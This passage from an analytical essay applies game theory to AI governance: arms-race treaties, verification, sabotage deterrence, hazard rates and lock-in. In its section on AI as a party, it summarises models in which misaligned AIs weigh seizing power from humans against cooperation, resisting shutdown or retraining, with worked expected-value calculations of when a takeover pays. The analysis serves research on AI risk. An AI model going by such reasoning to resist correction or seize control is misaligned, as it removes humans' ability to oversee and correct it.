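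The standard equilibrium test also checks only one party at a time, so it can miss a group that would gain by moving together. Suppose each of the five companies gets 3 under the treaty. If one leaves alone, the others cut it off from chips and customers and it gets 1, so the treaty passes the test. But if three companies can get 4 each by leaving together and sharing their research, the treaty has a serious weakness. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group can make all its members better off by moving together.

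A division of a fixed sum is especially hard to protect against groups that would gain by changing it together. Suppose three equal blocs of voters each get a third of the AI dividend and can change the split by majority vote. Two of them can vote to take half each and leave the other bloc with nothing. The excluded bloc can then offer one of those two 60% and keep 40% for itself. Any division loses to some other division that two blocs prefer, so a scenario with a fixed dividend needs something besides majority voting to keep the shares in place, such as a constitution that is hard to amend.

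A party may also consist of several decision-makers. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. If governments don't, a country can be in a stag hunt while its leading company is in a prisoner's dilemma. In the numerical example, a country that would bear a cost of 3 from accelerating is better off holding back. A company that expected the whole gain of 2.4 but only a tenth of the cost would accelerate. An analyst should therefore ask who inside each state decides on the next training run, and what that person or company stands to lose.

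### When one of the parties is an AI

AI systems belong on the list of parties if they have their own goals and can act on them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a game between humans and AIs whose goals differ from theirs. The AIs could win a conflict but aren't certain to. Each side can ignore the other or attack. For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them, and for the AIs it means permanently taking power from humans. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack.

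The humans have factions too. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit of replacing it with a more useful one, but the AI might retaliate against anyone who would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein point out that most of the risk therefore falls on other people.

They first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make them work, and in one version of the game the AIs obey for a payoff of 1,500 while humans get 3,500. This is an equilibrium, because the AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone. But it depends on how much there is to share. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

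Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs own property and make contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each side earns 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which lasting trade and mutual attack are both equilibria.

This calculation ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but that is true only for very patient parties. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The total passes 5,000 only if the loss per trade is below 0.06%. With daily trades, this allows a discount of about 20% a year, so the condition is easy to meet. With a few large trades a year, the argument fails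 unless each earns far more than 3. It also fails if AIs become so capable that humans have nothing to offer them, as Salib and Goldstein accept.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares what an AI can expect from cooperating with humans and from seizing control. The AI earns a reward r at each step, values each step's reward at γ times the previous step's, and faces a probability p per step that humans shut it down. If it keeps cooperating, it can expect r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it seizes control at once, it loses C but then runs undisturbed, which is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains by seizing control unless C is more than about 49r. With γ at 0.9 and the same p, it would not gain even if C were zero.

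Saklakov proves that if the AI loses nothing by confrontation, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans who understand this will try to shut it down first. The proof assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the AI in the example would need about a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. Humans could also remove the AI's motive for confrontation by promising to keep the chance of shutdown below about 1 in 10,000 per step. But the AI would have to believe that they would keep that promise as it grew more powerful, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that the AI would believe this.

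The two models differ in what an AI loses if humans are gone. In Saklakov's model, the AI keeps earning r. If trade with humans roughly doubled the AI's reward, cooperation would be the better choice in the example even if a takeover were free and certain to succeed. Anyone whose scenario depends on peaceful trade with AIs should therefore say what humans can sell them, and for how long.

### Guessed payoffs, irrational leaders and several equilibria

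Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these games, and specialists don't even agree on which dangers to count. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within more people's reach. The size of the payoffs can also matter. Salib and Goldstein say that only their order does, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but their scheme for a right not to be deleted works at 5,000 and fails at 3,999, even though the original game's payoffs are in the same order. It is safer to report the point at which the answer changes, such as a 10% chance of doom, and let readers judge which side of it the world is on.

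Leaders are not always rational. The test doesn't require them to be perfectly so, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race can reach the equilibrium without solving any equations, if each cuts safety a little whenever a rival does. But leaders may still act against their interests, by breaking a treaty out of pride or fear or by keeping one out of conscience. A scenario writer can include such a leader, provided they say so and explain what happens when somebody else takes over.

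A game with several equilibria is harder to judge, because the payoffs alone may not determine which one the parties reach. One common rule favours the equilibrium that is safer when neither side knows what the other will do. In the human-AI game, trade meets that standard once each side expects to earn more than 6,000 from it, which takes more than 2,000 trades. Peace is already an equilibrium above 1,667 trades, but between 1,667 and 2,000, a party that thinks war and peace are equally likely does better by attacking.

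Salib and Goldstein think law can help here even if it doesn't change the payoffs. Humans could give AIs the right to make contracts, which would show that humans value trade and intend to continue it, and so give the AIs more reason to expect peace. A public treaty could do the same for two states. A scenario that relies on the better of two equilibria should include an event like this and explain why every party would find it credible.

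## Measuring the incentive to break the arrangement

The treaty looked unstable in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the two states played only once. Real states and companies deal with each other for years, so a state that cheats now may lose the benefits of the treaty for a long time. The defection test compares that loss with what the state gains by cheating before anyone responds.

### When the threat of ending the deal is enough

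Suppose two states collect the payoffs of that prisoner's dilemma every year: T = 5 for cheating alone, R = 3 when both comply, and P = 1 once both have abandoned the treaty. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, which means it complies until it catches the other cheating and then never complies again. Let the discount factor d be the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now, and let k be the number of years before the other side catches the cheat and responds.

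A state that always complies gets R / (1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k years and P in every later year, which comes to (T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ) / (1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the right side of the inequality is 0.5. If the other party responds after one year, d must be at least 0.5. If it responds after four years, d must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5.

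The political scientist James Fearon derived the same condition for a continuous-time model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He also showed that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If the treaty gives one state 4 a year and the other 2, the right side of the condition rises to 0.75 for the disadvantaged state. At d = 0.95, that state complies only if inspectors catch cheating within five years, compared with 13 years under equal terms.

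The value of d also has to cover the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new invention makes the treaty pointless, d falls from 0.95 to about 0.86, and the inspectors have only four years instead of thirteen.

Patience makes a treaty easier to keep but harder to agree on. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible treaties, each preferring a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Suppose the treaties split the gains 70–30 and 30–70, and each state loses half the total gain every year without a deal. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is 15 months when they discount the future at 20% a year, and five years when they discount it at 5%. Better terms are worth more to a patient state, so it holds out longer. In a race to AGI, a five-year wait could use up the time the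 treaty was meant to provide.

Fearon adds that states won't negotiate seriously over a treaty they expect to be unenforceable. Past arms control treaties therefore come mostly from cases where monitoring looked feasible, so their success is weak evidence that monitoring AI would work.

Inspectors also make mistakes. In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky, two partners get 2 each per round if both make an effort, and everyone sees a good or bad signal about what they did. Suppose the signal is good 90% of the time when both make an effort. Under a grim trigger, where one bad signal ends cooperation for good, the partnership has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds, even if nobody cheats. The partners can forgive some bad signals, but if they forgive too many, cheating becomes worthwhile. If one partner's cheating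 lowers the chance of a good signal to 60%, the best either can average when both follow the same rule is about 1.67, however patient they are.

If there is a separate signal about each partner, the one under suspicion can pay the other a fine, and the partnership can continue. Wolitzky shows that sufficiently patient partners then average the full payoff of 2. A treaty that fines a named offender should therefore last longer than one whose only penalty is ending the agreement.

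### A head start that nobody can punish

The condition above assumes that the others can still punish a cheater after catching it. A state that secretly trained a much stronger AI might be too powerful to punish by the time it was caught. It would then get T forever, and since T is greater than R, no discount factor would make complying the better choice.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because he would already be dead.

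The deal then rests on the chance q that the others catch the cheat in time. If T, R and P now stand for average payoffs over the cheat's whole future, cheating is worth qP + (1 − q)T. Complying is at least as good when

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the same fraction as before, but it now gives the minimum chance the inspectors need of catching a cheat in time, instead of how patient the states must be. With the original payoffs, the inspectors need a 50% chance. If winning the race were worth 21 instead of 5, they would need 90%. A harsher punishment lowers the minimum. With T back at 5 and P at −7, they would need only 17%.

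The speed of AI research affects q even if the inspectors stay equally good. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching a cheat each month. If it takes the cheat two years to get beyond punishment, the chance of catching it in time is 71%. If faster research cuts that to six months, the chance falls to 26%. A description of a scenario that relies on inspection should therefore include how quickly a cheat could get beyond punishment.

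### Why a declining side may fight

A party that expects a rival to become stronger may also break an arrangement, even if everyone has kept it so far. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer. But the rising side can't commit to respecting that division once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

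In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates how large a change in power has to be to break the arrangement. Suppose A and B divide a yearly benefit worth 1. A would win a war with probability p today and p + Δ once its power has grown. War permanently destroys a share c of the benefit, and the winner takes the rest.

If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − c) a year. If it waits, A will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − c) by fighting and will accept nothing less, so B can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − c). If B is patient enough to ignore what it gets before the shift, fighting now is better when

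Δ > c / (1 − c).

Powell's own condition, in these symbols, is Δ(1 − c) > c, which is the same inequality rearranged.

For example, suppose war destroys 20% of the benefit and A's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 80%. B can expect 0.48 a year by fighting now and at most 0.36 by waiting, so it fights. A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, which is better for both, since A can expect only 0.32 from a war today. But A will be able to get 0.64 by fighting later, so B has no reason to believe that A would keep to that split. If A's chance were going to rise only to 60%, B could keep 0.52 by waiting, and peace would be possible.

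| Share of the benefit that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes fighting rational |
|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

A war between nuclear powers would probably belong in the bottom row, but a cheap attack on a rival's data centres could belong in the top row.

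Powell's threshold assumes a case favorable to peace, in which B keeps everything the two sides gain by not fighting. In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising side makes the demands and keeps those gains itself, so a patient B fights over much smaller shifts. At a discount factor of 0.95, B fights if the rising side's chance of winning will grow from 40% to 50%, even if B loses the equivalent of two years of the entire benefit by fighting. Peace is therefore possible below Powell's threshold, but it may still depend on the rising side demanding less than it could.

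The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 40% to 80% in equal yearly steps, and B's discount factor is 0.95. B does better to fight at once if the rise takes three years, but if it takes ten, A can give B enough meanwhile to make waiting worthwhile. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's account of war as failed bargaining to conflict between humans and AI systems. Drawing on a 1996 paper by Fearon, Goldstein concludes that sudden jumps in capability may be among the most dangerous kinds of power shift. AI systems that improve their own successors could produce such jumps. One of Goldstein's remedies is a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, which would also help two rival states if it kept each year's shift small.

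Patience helps a treaty survive the temptation to cheat, but it makes this problem worse. Tingley points out in *The Dark Side of the Future* that a side facing a loss of bargaining strength has more reason to fight the more it values the future. In the example with a single jump to 80%, if B valued next year only half as much as this year, it would accept what it could get now and wait rather than fight.

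People disagree about how much AGI would shift the balance. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, meaning no coalition could constrain it afterwards. One reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because a rival's nuclear forces would be very hard to neutralise completely.

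These two estimates can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched today, and a decisive advantage would make victory certain. A 50% chance of such an advantage raises the leader's expected chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and a 10% chance raises it by five. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, Delaney's estimate is at or above the threshold for fighting, and the reader's is far below it. If war destroys half, neither estimate justifies fighting.

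The theory has some historical support, but few pure cases. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly have promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them much more willing to risk war.

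Concessions can shift power too. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a single concession can if it shifts the balance of power by more than the threshold. So a treaty that required a state to hand over most of its AI chips in one day might fail, while the same transfer in twenty stages could succeed.

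Leaders may also gain from a war that leaves their country worse off. Powell models a country with two factions, in which the one in power takes most of the country's share. Suppose a faction takes 80% if it stays in power and 20% if it doesn't. Its chance of staying is 50% in peacetime and 90% after a victory. The country has a 60% chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of the benefit the two countries are dividing. The ruling faction would then fight for any peaceful share below 71%, but the other country won't concede more than 68%, so they go to war even though a deal would leave both countries better off.

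### Does the same head start make racing irrational?

A decisive advantage tempts states to cheat, but a state that cheats successfully may also endanger itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and derive three dangers from them.

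Racing could lead to war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was happening, but then it would have no one to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold off if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals that can steal the research will keep up, and those that can't will have more reason to attack.

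The makers could also lose control of the system, and an AI that could defeat the world's armies would threaten them too. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so quickly that rivals can't catch up or intervene, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if the makers keep control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country, which could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

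Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Those last two numbers appear to be reversed, because as printed, restraint is always better. With the numbers swapped, each state needs to be only 11% sure of the other's restraint for restraint to be the better choice.

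In a much less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. If building also carried a 20% risk of a war that it considered equally bad, the total risk of building would rise to 28%, and the confidence it needs would fall to 72%. The argument is sound given these numbers, but how much trust the states need depends on risks that nobody has measured.

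Fearon would probably worry less about trust. He thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they can talk to each other. A more serious difficulty is that the concentration of power, which Katzke and Futerman count as a harm to the country, could benefit the people running the project. As in Powell's model of factions, those people might race even if doing so left their country worse off.

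### Verification

Verification can raise q, the chance of catching a cheat in time, and shorten k, the delay before the others respond. It can also make states more willing to trust each other in a stag hunt. But inspectors may learn things that threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman report that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. A treaty needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying without exposing its defences.

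Vaynman and Volpe argue that the trade-off is easiest to manage for a technology whose military and civilian uses look different and which isn't woven into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres, which other states can observe from outside, and because nobody would depend on a superintelligence that didn't exist yet. They accept that this could change if training needed much less hardware. They also expect states to tolerate some loss of secrecy, given how much a treaty would be worth to them.

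One of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grow slowly. If so, the distinction Katzke and Futerman rely on would be hard to draw, because the companies' ordinary work would lead gradually to the system the treaty bans. The treaty would then need to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, even if that limit matches the danger only roughly.

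Delaney notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity much more easily than they can tell what it is running. He expects more openness to lower the risk of war overall, since rivals who agree about their relative strength can bargain more easily. But it could also alarm a state that had not realised how far behind it was. Inspection doesn't remove the commitment problem. If two states know exactly how strong each will be in three years, that knowledge may lead the one that will be weaker to attack.

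### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring a race with threats, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the same title, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can dominate its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Its rivals have reason to sabotage the project in both cases, and a state that expects this may not start. The rivals' options range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. AI 2040's Plan A includes a similar threat, called mutually assured compute destruction.

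In the defection test, the threat of sabotage works like inspection backed by a penalty. Suppose sabotage would reduce the racing state's payoff to P = 1. If racing without being sabotaged yields T = 5 and keeping to the arrangement yields R = 3, the chance of successful sabotage must be at least 50% to remove the incentive to race. If rivals have an 80% chance each of noticing the project in time, deciding to act and succeeding, the combined chance is 51%, which is just enough. At 70% each, it is 34%, and the state does better by racing.

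MAIM also addresses a commitment problem on the declining side. Fearon observes that a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit itself to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. A credible promise to sabotage any project that crosses a certain line would be such a commitment.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs clearly communicated red lines that the parties can monitor, and rivals able and willing to act. One possible red line is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. But it is unclear what the line should be, how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require, whether sabotage would work more than once, and whether leaders would order it. Security at the AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see what was happening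 and interfere.

That balance may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but warns that better surveillance might make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A leader might well doubt that a rival would start a war between nuclear powers over a training run. A rival that expected this doubt might act earlier, while it still had milder options.

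A state may have other reasons to strike first. Powell applies his threshold to the gap between a state's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when it is attacked. If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake, a gap of more than 25 percentage points leaves no division that both sides would respect. If an exchange of sabotage destroys only 2%, a gap of about two points is enough. The comparison isn't exact, since war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage may only delay a project. But a delay can be valuable to a state whose own project is still running.

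Fearon is sceptical that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle. His argument is a reasonable answer to the claim that MAIM would collapse at once, but it also suggests that MAIM would be most fragile during a crisis over something else.

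Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They say states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is which measures would stabilise the situation. They are probably right about the threats. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise treats the original argument as partly a forecast of what great powers will do. But if the forecast is right, it shows only that states would have a motive for sabotage, not that each would wait for the other to cross an agreed line.

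The cost of maintaining a threat can also give a state a reason to break the arrangement. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that if the United States had to stay ready to retaliate indefinitely, the expense might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may attack a rival it could deter, if deterring it forever would cost more than a war. An assessment of a scenario that relies on MAIM for thirty years should therefore include the cost of thirty years of spying and preparation.

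### AI systems that enforce agreements

If nobody can make powerful states keep their promises, advanced AI might be able to. Citizens can trust each other's contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but rival states have never trusted an institution above them with enough force to do the same. Both sides might trust an AI system with that role if they could examine how it worked and satisfy themselves that it would follow a fixed set of rules. They might train it together or keep joint custody of it.

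A more modest version is treaty-following AI, in which each party's own systems refuse to help break the treaty. Suppose two companies agree to split the profits from AGI. One may fear that the other's AI will earn money through separate businesses and send it straight to shareholders, keeping it out of the company's accounts. If each company can check that the other's AI would refuse to do this, the promise to share is easier to believe. The check must not expose trade secrets, so it also involves the trade-off between transparency and security. Delaney similarly suggests that a country's promises would be more credible if its superintelligence were unwilling to help it disempower other countries. He also mentions using reliable lie detection to test whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign.

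A serious objection is that enforcement may come too late. The systems that could enforce a treaty may come out of the same research that gives one side its lead. If a declining state expects to lose most of its power in two years, the prospect of a trustworthy enforcer in four years gives it no reason to wait. Supporters can answer that faster progress raises the stakes and so gives everyone more reason to negotiate. But higher stakes also give states more reason to attack, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. Treaty-following AI may be ready sooner because it doesn't need superhuman ability or control over weapons, though it does require reliable tests of what an AI will do when breaking the treaty would benefit its owner.

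Giving an enforcer its own weapons is also difficult because handing them over shifts power. If one side gives up most of its forces before the other does, the shift may be large enough to start the war the enforcer was supposed to prevent. The two sides could disarm in small steps, but this takes time, and they need to verify each step before the enforcer is strong enough to do it for them.

The ability to make binding commitments also has drawbacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but also change how bargaining and conflict work. An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. If two sides each committed in advance to accepting no less than 60% of the benefits, they could not reach an agreement.

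Perfect enforcement could also delay the agreement. In Fearon's 1998 model, states hold out longer when they expect the terms to last. A treaty that an AI would enforce forever would give each side a strong reason to insist on better terms before signing. Meanwhile, the research that makes the treaty urgent would continue.

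## Testing whether the arrangement lasts under competition, drift and shocks

An arrangement can fail even if it starts as an equilibrium and nobody cheats. The earlier tests hold the payoffs, the parties and their values fixed, but all of these may change over thirty years, so the durability test takes such changes into account. For example, a cheaper way of training AI might raise the payoff from breaking a treaty. A sixth company might catch up with the five that signed. A leader who feared losing control of AI might retire and be replaced by someone who doesn't share that fear.

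### Small pushes, large shocks and slow erosion

In the stag hunt between two states, each gets 3 if both keep the treaty and 2 if it cheats alone. Keeping the treaty is the better choice for a state that is at least 50% sure the other will keep it. Suppose each is normally 90% sure.

A false rumour about a secret data centre lowers that confidence to 70%. Both states still comply, the next inspection finds nothing, and confidence returns to 90%, so the treaty recovers from this small shock. A bigger scare that lowers confidence to 40% would end the treaty, because both states would then do better by cheating. Once both cheat, neither gains by stopping alone.

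Slow erosion can end the treaty without a scare. If the payoff from cheating alone rises by 0.1 a year as training gets cheaper, the confidence each state needs rises from 50% to 67% after five years and 91% after nine. The treaty fails in the ninth year, even though a lone cheat would still get only 2.9, less than the 3 each state gets when both comply. Erosion also makes the treaty more vulnerable to shocks. The rumour that did no harm at the start would have ended the treaty after six years, when each state needed to be 71% sure.

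The inspection reports alone would have shown eight perfect years. A better measure is the margin between how sure the states are and how sure they need to be.

### The arithmetic of hazard rates

The hazard rate h is the chance that an arrangement still in place at the start of a year will end during that year. If h is constant, the chance that the arrangement survives t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. The table gives the chance of survival for three constant rates and two falling ones.

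| Hazard rate | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% every year | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% at first, halving after 10 years, then after 20 more, then after 40 more, and so on | 69% | 29% | 10% |

An arrangement with a 1% chance of failing each year will probably end within 70 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting thirty years, its annual chance of failure can be no higher than about 0.35%. An analyst can estimate this annual chance, h, from the record of similar arrangements, as statistical forecasts of state collapse do, or use a judgement like the collapse estimate for Plan A.

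Whether the hazard rate falls over time can matter more than whether it starts low. If the rate drops by a tenth each year, nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades, and an arrangement that gets through them will probably last indefinitely. With the slower fall in the last row, the risks keep adding up and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how a hazard might fall. A dominant power could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to secure a few centuries, learning to build more reliable institutions along the way.

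When an arrangement's hazard rate is unknown, its chance of survival should be found by averaging the chances under each possible rate, not by averaging the rates. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is either 0.6% or 90%, which averages to about 46%. Using the average rate of 2.55% would give only 8%. If the arrangement then lasts fifty years, the probability that it has the lower rate rises to about 93%. A long record can therefore make an arrangement look safer even though nobody has improved it.

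Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how long an arrangement lasts. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up both technological progress and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power. If events came ten times as fast, a 1% chance each year that the arrangement ends would become nearly 10%, and its chance of lasting a decade would fall from 90% to 37%.

Christian Tarsney uses similar arithmetic in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) to examine whether people can predictably affect the far future. He models "exogenous nullifying events", which are later events that wipe out the difference an action made. Such an event may destroy what the action achieved, or it may bring about the same result where nobody had acted. If these events arrive at a constant rate r, the expected difference after time t is proportional to e^(−rt).

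Suppose a treaty has a 0.5% chance per year of collapsing, and without it states would have had a 2% chance per year of agreeing on one anyway. The treaty has a 61% chance of lasting a century without a break. But the effect of signing it fades at the combined rate of 2.5% per year, so only about 8% of that effect remains after a century. The 0.5% rate is enough to judge whether the treaty will last, but someone deciding whether to spend a career on getting it signed this year needs the combined rate.

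### The case for extreme durability

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't argue that anyone will or should build one. They begin with past regimes, which ended because foreign armies invaded, rulers died and left successors with other ideas, new technology favoured new values, or the regime's own soldiers joined a revolt. AGI might remove all these causes.

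An institution could use AI to preserve its goals in far more detail than a written constitution allows. Nobody can ask the people who wrote an ancient text what they would have thought about a new technology, but an institution's founders could spend years explaining its purpose to an AI system and working through difficult cases with it. Their successors could then consult a fresh copy of that system whenever a hard question came up.

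Digital storage could keep those goals free of copying errors. For example, a computer could keep five copies of every bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. At an error rate typical of ordinary computer memory, a petabyte of data would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one lasting error in a billion years. Further copies on other continents would protect the data from fires and earthquakes.

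The institution would also need loyal enforcers, which could be AI systems with the right goals. Watching the population would be affordable too. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two more decades at that pace would bring the cost down to about $2,400 a year.

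Finally, the argument assumes that the institution has no rival. The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the great powers agreed to set it up. It then only has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or leaving for space. An alien civilisation could still upset it, but probably not for a very long time.

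Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that AI systems would take on the intended goals and keep them. An AI that acts in a changing world has to keep learning, and its values may shift as it learns, much as people's do. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly. But the institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, have older copies supervise the more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among many copies. With no competitors to keep up with, it could also use slow and expensive methods to align its AI. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

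But a vote among copies removes only errors that differ between copies. One reader imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much happiness as possible, whose AI systems all share a flaw in their reasoning. If one came up with a bad argument for a more efficient kind of happiness, the rest would accept it. Finnveden replied that a very cautious civilisation could forbid its AI systems from doing anything like philosophy, but that this seemed like a bad idea. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. Their case is weaker for a society that keeps learning, which most attractive scenarios require.

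The argument also assumes that there is no rival, so it does not apply to many scenarios. The five companies and their home states are one another's rivals, so it would apply to them only if they merged their forces or handed them to a common enforcer.

A world with several powers may not stay that way. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody locks in a permanent order, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is 63%. An open society also has some chance of ending each year. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. It would use some of the same methods as a permanent dictatorship, but people could still change its course.

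### When institutions stop needing people

An institution can also survive in name but stop serving the people it was meant for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to economies, cultures and states without any AI system trying to seize power. Duvenaud, whose doubts about the dividend appeared earlier, co-wrote the paper.

People now keep institutions responsive by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and by doing work that the institutions depend on. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it. States that live on oil revenue come closest, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

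Competition could remove the dependence step by step. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets AI make them faster. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI will soon make worthless, so AI replaces workers faster. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and machines take over policing and defence. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

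Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people live well and may even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A scenario in which people prosper rules out only absolute disempowerment, and perhaps only for a while.

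The obvious remedies may create new problems. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but gains power over people who depend on its payments. The dividend in the five-company world has the same weakness.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but people usually notice what is happening to them and organise. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI will be enough to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote, and so will be able to regulate AI and tax it to support those who lose their jobs.

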